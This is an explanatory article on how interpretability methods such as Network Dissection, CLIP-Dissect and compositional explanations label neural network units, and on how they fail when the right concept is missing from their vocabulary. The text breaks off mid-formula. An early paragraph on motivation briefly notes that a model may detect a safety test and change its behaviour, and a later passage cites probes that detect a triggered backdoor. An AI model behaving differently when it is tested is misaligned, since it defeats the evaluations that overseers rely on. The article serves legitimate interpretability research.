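# Explaining a neural network's units when the right concept is not on the list

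## Units, concepts and explanations chosen from a list

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network. One of its older tasks is to describe in words what a single part of a network detects, such as lamps or dogs. Many methods take the description from a closed vocabulary, a list of human concepts drawn up before anyone looked at the network. They return the best match on the list even when the right concept is missing from it.

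A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a stretch of text, through layers of simple numerical elements, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. A unit is whichever part someone wants to explain. It may be a single neuron or, in many image networks, a channel, which applies the same small pattern-matcher at every position in the image. For each input, a neuron outputs a number, called its activation, while a channel outputs a grid of activations, one per position. To find out what activates a unit, a researcher runs a collection of images or texts, called the probe set, through the network and records the activations. An explanation is a guess about what the strongly activating inputs have in common.

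Researchers make such guesses partly out of scientific interest. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined networks whose training labels named only kinds of place, such as kitchen or coast. The project's web page shows single units in one of these networks that respond to heads and to lamps, which nobody had taught the network to find. The other motive is safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can compute identical outputs in different ways, one robust and the other relying on a brittle shortcut, and that a model may detect that it is undergoing a safety test and change its behaviour. A correct account of what the units detect would provide evidence that tests of outputs cannot, but a wrong account would give false assurance.

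### Network Dissection

Researchers at first labelled units by eye, looking at the image patches that activated a unit most and writing down a phrase. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) note in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the Network Dissection paper, that labelling by eye does not scale to large networks. Their Network Dissection method automated the labelling.

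The list came from Broden, a set of images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. The 1,197 concepts include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Every concept corresponds to an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", left out 29 words that they thought too general, and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. These choices are sensible, but each one removes concepts, and the procedure cannot identify a unit that detects the left side of something, for example.

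The procedure then treats each unit as if it were meant to outline one of the concepts. It collects the unit's activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold T that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that P(a > T) = 0.005. Each unit has its own threshold, which makes units with large and small activations comparable. The unit's grid of activations is coarser than the image, so the procedure interpolates it to the image's size and marks every pixel at or above T. This gives a binary mask M(x) for each image x, which is on where the unit fires strongly and off elsewhere.

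Broden supplies a second mask, L(x), which is on wherever annotators marked the concept in question. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. The procedure computes the IoU for every concept on the list and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

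The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. When the two regions are equal in size, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8% of each lies inside the other. Good units score much higher. In ResNet-152, a deep image network, the best train detector scored 0.293 and the best dog detector 0.216. Low scores partly reflect differences in size, though. If a unit's masks cover 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every masked pixel falls inside the concept. Bau and colleagues wanted mainly to compare whole networks, and they report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. This is a reasonable defence of 0.04 for comparing networks, but a weaker one for trusting the label on a particular unit.

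Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer and only 37% in the first. They accepted labels written by people for 91% and 82%, respectively. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to the list, because Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of those units well.

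Bau and colleagues tested one version of the concern that a list of 1,197 concepts would find matches for anything. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a blend of the old ones but the layer as a whole held the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This suggests that the matches, at least as a group, depend on something particular to the real units, but the experiment cannot show that any single label is the right one.

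### Why there is always a match

A unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU. Ties aside, one concept on the list always scores highest, so every unit gets a best match, even one that outputs noise. The threshold still selects 0.5% of positions for that unit, and one of the 1,197 concepts will overlap with them more than the others do. Only the cut-off can withhold the label, and it tests the size of the overlap, which doesn't show whether a concept missing from the list would match better.

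Bau and colleagues warn that a unit which matches a concept absent from Broden will not score well. A low score at least raises a doubt, but a unit can also score well by overlapping heavily with a concept close to its true one. They label one unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the cut-off, and note in the caption that it fires on white ellipsoids as well as jets. "White ellipsoid" may well be the better description, but it cannot appear in a list of single English words. A unit in the same layer with the label "dog", at 0.152, also fires on horses. In other cases it is hard to tell which label is right. For example, human annotators wrote "horizontal lines" for a unit that the procedure matched to "crosswalk".

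*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes two further complaints. The first is that only a small fraction of units have an overlap above 0.04, even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues ranked as the most interpretable architecture. The second is that overlap does not establish that the network uses the unit for that concept. Someone would have to remove the unit and see what changes. This second complaint applies to every method that only correlates activations with labels.

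### A much longer list

The obvious remedy for a list that is too short is to lengthen it, but with pixel labels this takes a lot of work, because somebody has to outline each new concept in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids the outlines by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors, and an image and a phrase that fits it get similar vectors.

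Their method first takes the inner product of each probe image's vector with each listed word's vector, which gives a table of how well each word suits each image. It then records the unit's average activation on each image. Finally, it gives the unit the word whose column in the table is most similar to those activations. Plain cosine similarity worked badly for this last step. The score that worked best, SoftWPMI, is roughly log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word), where λ sets the weight of the second term. The score rises when CLIP matches the word to the images that activate the unit most, and falls when the word would also suit other units' top images.

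The default list is the 20,000 most common English words, and the probe images need no labels. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. The label chosen for each unit is still the highest-scoring entry on a list.

Oikarinen and Weng also ran what is probably the clearest test of how much the list matters. The correct label for each unit in a classifier's last layer is known, because it is the name of the class the unit stands for. They compared the chosen labels with those names using a model that scores the similarity of two phrases, where identical phrases score 1. They kept the network, the probe images and the scoring rule the same throughout.

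| Word list given to CLIP-Dissect | Similarity to the true class name |
|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 true class names | 0.97 |

When the list included each unit's true name, the method picked that name for 95% of units. Most of the error in the upper rows therefore comes from the vocabulary, and expanding it from 3,000 to 20,000 words removed only a modest part of that error.

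Neurons in hidden layers have no known correct labels, and CLIP-Dissect gives each one the highest-scoring concept on the list, whether or not it fits. It returned "music" for one early neuron in ResNet-152 that human annotators could not interpret, and "zebra" for another that probably detects stripes. Oikarinen and Weng propose a cut-off on the similarity score, set so that human evaluators were fairly satisfied with the labels above it. In their two test networks, 20–30% of neurons fall below it. But human ratings do not sharply separate real labels from random ones. In Oikarinen and Weng's crowdsourced study, real labels averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, and words drawn at random from the list averaged 2.61.

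*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ran Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 over 100 resampled datasets. It found that CLIP-Dissect tends to choose more abstract concepts and sometimes captures ones that Network Dissection misses.

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect are no longer current research, but their method is still used. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), for example, labels neurons in models that read mammograms by choosing the highest-scoring concept from a predefined set. Newer methods relax the reliance on a fixed list to varying degrees. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) object to the "closed-world assumption" that hand-made labels impose, and use a segmentation model to draw masks for any concepts the user types in. They then search for the formula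 over those concepts, such as "cat AND white", with the highest IoU, so the explanation is still limited to concepts on the user's list. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a vision-language model proposes three candidate labels for each unit after viewing its nine top images, and in one version it also sees nine contrasting images. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed list and have a language model and an image generator propose and refine concepts in a loop. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, recount a similar move in work on language models, towards descriptions written freely by another language model.

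### Methods in which the user names the concept first

Other methods start from a concept and look for it in the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept with examples. For stripes, the user gathers photographs of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points in the direction activations move as inputs become more striped.

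The vector v is then used to measure the concept's influence on a class. For an image x of a zebra, ∇h(x) · v is the rate at which the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations shift towards "striped". The concept's overall score for the class is the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive.

Probes are a related method. They are small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a layer's activations, without testing whether those activations influence the network's output. They can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected whether a backdoor planted in a language model had been triggered, with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

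Each concept activation vector (CAV) is trained for a single concept that the user chooses, so there are no other candidate labels to pick by mistake. However, the method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Kim and colleagues also warn that a random set of images "will still produce a CAV", just as a random unit still has a highest IoU. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This tests the result against chance, which a fixed IoU cut-off like 0.04 does not do.

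### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several things that people regard as unrelated. Barez and colleagues also require that altering the unit's activation changes the model's behaviour with respect to each of those things. A single label is wrong for a polysemantic unit even if every concept involved is on the list. The problem is worst in language models, where neurons that match one clean feature seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

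The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition: a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 31% of its strength along each neighbouring direction.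 This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. In real language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not prove superposition.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, the latents, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and then rebuilds h from z. The standard version is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises having many latents active, and λ sets the balance. If superposition is the right picture, each latent should come closer to a single feature than a neuron does, and many do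 look cleaner. But latents have their own defects. For example, a general latent can fail to fire because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. Feldhus and Kopf also point to negative results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes. Latents also still have to be named. The procedure in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, includes CLIP-Dissect with its fixed concept set, so it has the same vocabulary problem.

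### Four grades of "outside the vocabulary"

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it "need not admit a natural human description". What a network unit represents can therefore differ considerably from the meaning of the nearest word. It helps to distinguish four degrees of difference.

1. The concept has an ordinary name, and the list lacks it. The class names in the CLIP-Dissect test were often of this kind, and adding them to the list largely repaired the labels.
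2. No single word fits, but one sentence will do. Feldhus and Kopf give the example of a language-model component that is active when the prompt contains the phrase "come and go".
3. Only a long or mathematical description fits. Oikarinen and Weng concede that some neurons may compute a very complicated function, or do different things at different levels of activation. Elhage and colleagues imagine AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, relying on a chemical structure that people do not understand at first. A concept in this grade is hard to state, yet a person with enough time could learn it.
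4. People cannot learn the concept at all, from any description or any number of examples.

Researchers disagree about whether anything belongs to the fourth grade. Which of the first three grades a concept belongs to depends on who is trying to describe it and when. A term missing from a list of common English words may be routine for a radiologist, and a concept that takes a page to explain today may have a name in ten years.

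A low IoU or CLIP-Dissect score is equally consistent with all four grades. It can also come from a polysemantic unit that responds to two listed concepts and matches neither closely, in which case no concept is missing from the vocabulary.

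## Recognising that the right concept is missing from the list

Network Dissection withholds a label only when the best IoU is 0.04 or less, and a wrong label can score higher than that. Suppose a unit detects whiskers, but the list has no entry for them. The unit's masks cover 1,000 cells of the image grid. Whiskers cover 1,100 cells, 900 of which lie inside the masks, so the union is 1,200 cells and the IoU would be 0.75. The procedure never computes this IoU because nobody outlined the whiskers. It does compute the IoU for "fur", which covers 5,000 cells and shares 300 with the masks. The union is 5,700 cells, so the IoU is 0.053. If no other concept on the list scores higher, "fur" becomes the unit's explanation.

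The masks also overlap with fur far more than they would by chance. They contain the top 0.5% of positions, so their 1,000 cells come from a total of 200,000, of which fur covers 2.5%. Randomly placed masks would share about 25 cells with fur, but these share 300. Because whiskers grow next to fur, a test against chance would support the label "fur". Such a test can rule out noise, but it can't distinguish a concept from things that usually appear beside it.

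### Signs in the scores

A low best score is the obvious sign that the right concept is missing, but it has to be compared with the highest possible score, which is the smaller area divided by the larger. "Fur" could have reached 0.2 at most, and it scored about a quarter of that. "Whiskers" could have reached 0.91 and would have scored 0.75 if it had been on the list. When a score is far below its maximum, the difference in area does not fully explain why it is low.

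Near ties between unrelated labels are another warning that the right concept may be missing. Suppose "head" covers 8,000 cells and shares 440 with the masks. Its IoU is 0.0514, against 0.0526 for "fur", and a slightly different set of photographs could reverse that order. The published label doesn't show how close the two were, because Bau and colleagues keep only the top-ranked concept, though they accept that one unit may detect several. Anyone checking a label therefore needs the full ranking. Ties between words of similar meaning, such as "dog" and "puppy", are harmless, and a list of 20,000 common words will produce many of them.

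A label can also be much wider than the unit's response. IoU combines two fractions that are more informative separately. Only 6% of the fur cells activate the unit strongly, so someone who trusted the label would expect the unit to fire on a lot of fur that leaves it inactive. Only 30% of the unit's masks lie on fur, so most of what the unit responds to isn't covered by the label.

Finally, the label may change when the list does. Adding "whiskers" changes the label from "fur" to "whiskers", with a score 14 times higher, while deleting "fur" changes it to "head". People can't add a concept they haven't thought of, but they can try lists from different sources. If the label moves between unrelated words and the score stays poor, the right concept is probably missing from all the lists. If the label changes from "dog" to "spaniel" and the score improves, the new label is only more precise.

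### Low scores with other causes

The probe set may lack the inputs that the unit detects, which can harm the explanation about as much as a poor list does. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on a classifier's output units with different sets of probe images, always giving it the 1,000 correct class names so that the list was complete. The method named 95% of the units correctly with images from ImageNet, which the classifier was trained on. It named 70.5% correctly with Broden's images and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of thing.

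CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect used it to identify 46 of 118 dog-breed units and 22 of 59 bird-species units. It named two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This works when the classifier and CLIP rank the same pictures as most like a heron, even though none of them shows one. Network Dissection could not do this, because the IoU is zero for any concept that no probe image contains. But CLIP-Dissect still got about 60% of those units wrong, and hidden units have no class names to check its answers against. One check that works for hidden units is to run many new images through the network. If some of them activate the unit far more than any probe image did, the probe set was inadequate.

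A list may also have the wrong level of detail. A unit that detects dogs in general would match each of 118 breed names only weakly, because each breed covers a small part of what activates the unit. The ranking would show this, since nearly all the top entries would be dog breeds. If the list has "dog" but the unit detects only spaniels' ears, the label is too broad, and the ranking is less useful for recognising the problem.

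The method can choose a concept at the wrong level of abstraction even when the list is adequate. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect labelled an early unit "underwater" when it probably detects blue, although "blue" is a common word. Human annotators made the same mistake. CLIP-Dissect also labelled several early units of a ResNet-50 "snorkeling", and it missed that a unit in another network responds to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such errors to the method's failure to separate a concept from the objects that appear with it.

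Network Dissection makes similar mistakes with colours. In the examples that Bau and colleagues show from AlexNet, it gave the label "veined" to a unit that people called "green", "sky" to one they called "blue" and "food" to one they called "orange". All three colours are in Broden. The threshold is probably the cause. Because the masks always cover 0.5% of positions, a perfect detector of something that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, and so fails. A perfect detector of something that covers less than 0.02% also fails, since its masks are more than 25 times too large. A common colour could easily cover more than 12.5% of the pixels and score lower than a smaller region that happens to be the same colour.

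Moving the threshold tests whether it, rather than the list, is causing the poor fit. If a listed concept's IoU rises sharply at another threshold, the list was adequate. For the whisker unit, no threshold would make "fur" fit well. The threshold also affects which images a person sees when inspecting a unit. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for the units they considered most interpretable. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but the wider samples contained quite different things that were only slightly related to the label, although colour units stayed more consistent. They partly expected this, because the probe set has few images of any one high-level concept.

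Polysemantic units can also produce low scores and near ties. If a unit's 1,000 cells divide evenly between two listed concepts of 5,000 cells each, both concepts get an IoU of 0.09. Together, those two labels account for all 1,000 cells, whereas "fur" and "head" leave at least 260 of 1,000 unexplained.

### How many units lack a good label

The exact share of units that Network Dissection leaves without a label is hard to determine. Zhou and colleagues measure a network's interpretability by the number of distinct concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once, and the share can't be calculated from that number. The closest evidence by layer comes from their study with human raters, which covered the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

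| AlexNet layer | Units | Units that people could not describe | Automatic labels that raters rejected, among describable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 41% | 63% |
| 2 | 256 | 51% | 44% |
| 3 | 384 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 384 | 33% | 41% |
| 5 | 256 | 24% | 29% |

Neither percentage counts units that fell below the 0.04 cut-off. The right-hand column is more useful because people could describe these units, but the procedure still chose a label that didn't fit. In the last layer, the failures are concentrated in categories where Broden has few entries. Broden has 47 textures, and raters accepted 96% of the human descriptions of texture units but 39% of the automatic labels. It has 468 scenes, and for scene units they accepted 81% of the human descriptions and 86% of the automatic labels. We would expect this pattern if the vocabulary were too limited, but the comparison covers only 23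 texture units and 21 scene units.

In CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng used a 20,000-word list and found that 30.3% of units in a ResNet-18 trained on places and 22.2% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored at or below their cut-off of 0.16. They call these units uninterpretable, meaning that they have no simple explanation, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Two evaluators rated the labels of 500 units against the units' top images, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Labels above the cut-off averaged 0.75, and those below it still averaged 0.53. Many low-scoring labels were therefore at least partly right, and some of the others may have failed only because the list lacked the right word.

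Depth also mattered in this study, but in a different way. The labels scored highest in the first of the five layers examined, averaging about 0.81 in both networks, and lowest in the fourth layer of the ResNet-18, averaging 0.41. Units in the middle of a network often detect something between a colour and an object, and ordinary vocabulary probably has the fewest words for such things.

An experiment on layer width raises the same problem. Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and found detectors for many more distinct concepts. Widening it again, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase that number. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help in recognising places. Some of the extra units may also detect things that Broden doesn't list, which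 a count of Broden concepts would miss.

### Deleting a concept that is known to be right

Researchers can use output units to test how a method behaves when the right concept is known to be missing, because each of these units stands for a named class. They first run the method with the full list and record the label and its score. They then delete the unit's class name and any synonyms from the list and run the method again. Repeating this for every class gives two sets of scores, one with the right concept on the list and one without. A cut-off between the two sets can detect missing concepts if they barely overlap, but no cut-off on that score will be reliable if they overlap heavily.

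The effect of a missing concept depends on what else is on the list. Without "tabby", a method would probably return another kind of cat with a score nearly as high, and the mistake would do little harm. Without "volcano", it might return "smoke" or "mountain". An average over all classes would hide this difference, so it helps to record how close the nearest remaining concept is to the missing one.

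With an IoU method, deleting the top concept to see what replaces it takes almost no extra computation. Each concept's IoU is independent of the other entries, so the second-ranked concept moves into first place with its score unchanged. CLIP-Dissect, however, turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities that add up to one across the list, so deleting a word changes the scores of all the others. To keep the scores comparable, the researcher can keep the word in the calculation but prevent the method from choosing it. Because the scores depend on the whole list, a cut-off of 0.16 that suits one list of 20,000 words may not suit another list.

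Oikarinen and Weng replaced whole lists instead of deleting single entries. Besides common words and the true class names, they tried the Broden list of about 1,200 concepts, using the same probe images. Labels from Broden had a similarity of 0.42 to the true names, the same as labels from the list of 3,000 common words. Broden's entries were chosen as things that can be seen in pictures, while many common words name things that can't. How well a list suits the network seems to matter at least as much as its length.

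Oikarinen and Weng nearly ran a deletion test with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Broden includes the names of 267 of these classes but not the other 98. They measured accuracy only on the 267, since no answer could be exactly right for the rest. Those 98 classes would be well suited to studying what a method returns when the right name is missing.

Using Broden's images and concepts, Network Dissection named 43.8% of the 267 units correctly and CLIP-Dissect named 58.1%, even though the right name was on the list for every unit. A wrong label is therefore weak evidence of a missing concept unless the method is known to find the right one when it is listed.

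Even if the deletion check worked well on output units, the result would only partly apply to hidden units. Training pushes each output unit to match one named class but doesn't push hidden units to match any word. Hidden units may therefore score lower in general, and a cut-off set on output units would then flag too many of them.

### High-low frequency detectors

Some units in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, detect a coherent concept that had no entry on the concept list. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in one of the network's early layers that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other has a smooth or coarse pattern (low spatial frequency). A typical trigger is a sharply focused object, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the mesh of a microphone, in front of a blurred background.

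The article doesn't score these units against Broden or any other list, so we don't know how Network Dissection would label them. But a boundary between a fine texture and a coarse one doesn't fit any of Broden's categories. A much longer list of single words wouldn't help much either. For example, photographers call the look of an out-of-focus area "bokeh", but that word covers only one side of the boundary.

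Researchers found the units by systematically inspecting the early layers by hand. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the units in these layers into families, but acknowledges that while some families are probably "real", many are categories of convenience or low confidence. A name from such a survey needs independent support, and there is a good deal of it for the high-low frequency detectors.

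One line of evidence comes from feature visualisation, in which an optimiser starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates a unit as strongly as possible. The resulting images all had fine detail on one side and little on the other. This held even when the researchers set the optimiser to make the images as different from one another as possible, which should have exposed any second, unrelated trigger. They also found that some of the photographs that activated the units most had a change of frequency but no object edge, as in the text of a watermark, so the tempting label "object boundary" would have been wrong.

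The researchers then drew artificial patterns, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle. This is a stronger test than looking at top images, because the description predicts how the activation should change as the pattern changes.

The connections into the units agree with this account. The researchers split the incoming weights into two additive components. One combined earlier units that respond to fine patterns, and the other combined units that respond to coarse ones, in both cases largely regardless of angle. The fine component excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse component does the reverse. In the next layer, eight of the twenty units with the strongest connections to the detectors help detect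 boundaries. Similar units appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all at about 30% of the network's depth.

None of this required a word for the concept, which can be explained in one sentence. The hard part was thinking of it, because the researchers write that they would not have expected such a feature in advance, so they would not have put it on a list. The case is weak evidence of how common such units are, since it concerns fifteen units in a layer that experts had studied closely.

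Neuroscientists have since found something similar in mice, though they weren't looking for it. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied how much an image can change while a neuron in the primary visual cortex keeps responding. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded the neurons and trained a network to predict the responses. They used it to generate twenty images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible but all with a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum. When they showed such images to the mice, the neurons responded on average at 75% of the level of their response to the single best image.

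Many of the neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. One side responded to almost any sample of a preferred texture, and the other only to a fixed pattern. In about 77% of neurons, the texture side preferred the higher frequencies (finer detail). Ding and colleagues then filled bird outlines and their backgrounds with stripes of varying frequency and angle, and ran the pictures through the model. Of 1,200 modelled neurons, 99% responded most to a picture with a boundary. For 39%, the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency. Most simulated cells of the classic types, which respond to simple edges and stripes, instead preferred uniform stripes.

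Ding and colleagues write that this organisation "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors. They did not start from a list of candidate features, so they are unlikely to have found it just because they were looking for it. The match is still loose, because the boundary results are model predictions rather than recordings, and the fixed pattern on one side of a mouse neuron's field is more specific than the "coarse" half of an InceptionV1 detector.

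## Combining listed concepts into formulas

When no single concept on a list fits a unit, a combination of concepts may fit it better. A unit that responds to muddy rivers and green ponds matches "water" only loosely, but "water AND NOT blue" fits more closely. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection to search for such combinations, which they call compositional explanations.

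"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" keeps Network Dissection's masks, threshold and IoU score, and changes only the candidate explanations. Every listed concept is a formula. Joining two formulas with AND or OR, or putting NOT in front of one, makes another formula. Applying the same operations to the concepts' masks gives the formula's mask, so the mask for "water AND NOT blue" is on wherever annotators marked water but not blue.

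Suppose a unit's masks cover 100 cells of the image grid. "Water" covers 200 cells and shares 60 with the masks, so the union is 240 and the IoU is 0.25. Of the 200 water cells, 90 are blue, and the unit fires strongly on only 10 of those. Adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 110 cells, 50 of which are shared with the masks, so the union is 160 and the IoU is 0.31. The IoU rises because the longer formula excludes 80 cells where the unit doesn't fire strongly and only 10 where it does.

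A cell is a hit if the unit fires strongly there and a miss if it doesn't. An AND NOT term raises the IoU if the ratio of hits to misses among the cells it removes is below the current IoU. Here the ratio is 10/80, or 0.125, which is below the IoU of 0.25. An OR term raises the IoU if the ratio among the cells it adds is above the current IoU. When the IoU is 0.05, which is common for single concepts, an OR term needs only slightly more than one hit for every 20 misses, so long chains of ORs are easy to build.

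Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts. There are about 12 billion ways to chain three of them with AND, OR or AND NOT, and more than 10³⁴ ways to chain ten. That is far too many formulas to try, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search starts from the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, joins each of them to every concept on the list, scores the results and keeps the best ten. It repeats this with the new ten until the formulas reach a maximum length, scoring about 33,000 candidates each round. The search misses any formula whose early parts score badly, so it can't reach "A AND B" if neither A nor B is among the ten best single concepts, however well that formula would fit.

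### What the longer formulas showed

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excludes football fields. A reader can see from the formula that "sports field" is a better label than "bullring".

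The rise in IoU does not by itself show that the formulas are meaningful. A search that allows longer formulas still includes single concepts, so the best score can only stay the same or go up. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that lengthening a formula can artificially inflate its IoU. People have to judge whether the formulas mean anything, as Mu and Andreas did for 128 randomly chosen units.

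| What the unit seemed to detect | Units | Example (shortened to three concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, described by related words | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
| One visual idea, described by unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

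They therefore counted 69% of the units as coherent and 31% as polysemantic. The 28 coherent units with unrelated words in their formulas are the most relevant to the problem of a missing concept. One formula combined cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for those. The formula gave examples of the missing concept, and a person looking at the pictures worked out what they had in common. If the other 27 units are similar, the right concept was missing from the list for about a fifth of the sample. The count is subjective, though, because a person who didn't notice the rails would have called that unit polysemantic.

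The water unit in the table is real, and its IoU rises slightly as the formula grows, from 0.14 for "water" to 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 for the full formula. The unit contributes strongly to the network's score for "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". This is better evidence for the formula than the IoU scores, because the formula predicted a change in behaviour that nobody had used to find it. Several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake.

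### Formulas for sentences

Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their list contained parts of speech and the 2,000 most common words, with separate entries for the premise and the hypothesis. It also contained four measures of how many words the two sentences share. They added an operator that replaces a word with an OR of its five nearest neighbours in meaning.

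Many neurons followed crude shortcuts. One fires mainly when the hypothesis contains "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465, and makes the network more likely to predict "contradiction". Mu and Andreas took a premise about three women preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". This changed the correct answer from entailment to neither, but the network predicted "contradiction".

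The network that recognises places tended to be more accurate on images that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network the correlation was −0.60, meaning that it tended to be less accurate when high-IoU neurons were active. This is probably because a neuron in that network that a few words describe well is relying on a superficial cue.

Mu and Andreas call the function of one language neuron unclear, even though its IoU of 0.586 is the highest among the language examples they print. Its formula requires that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", and most sentence pairs meet those conditions. A formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so an uninformative formula can score above 0.5 if the neuron fires on more than half of all inputs.

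### Weighted sums instead of logic

Formulas need binary masks, which discard the strength of each activation. Suppose a unit outputs 9 for snow, 3 for dogs and 0 for everything else. With a threshold of 5, the mask leaves out the response to dogs. With a threshold of 2, the best formula is "snow OR dog", which doesn't show that snow activates the unit three times as strongly. The weighted sum 9 × snow + 3 × dog includes both concepts and the strength of the unit's response to each.

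Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe units with such sums. The predicted activation for an image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

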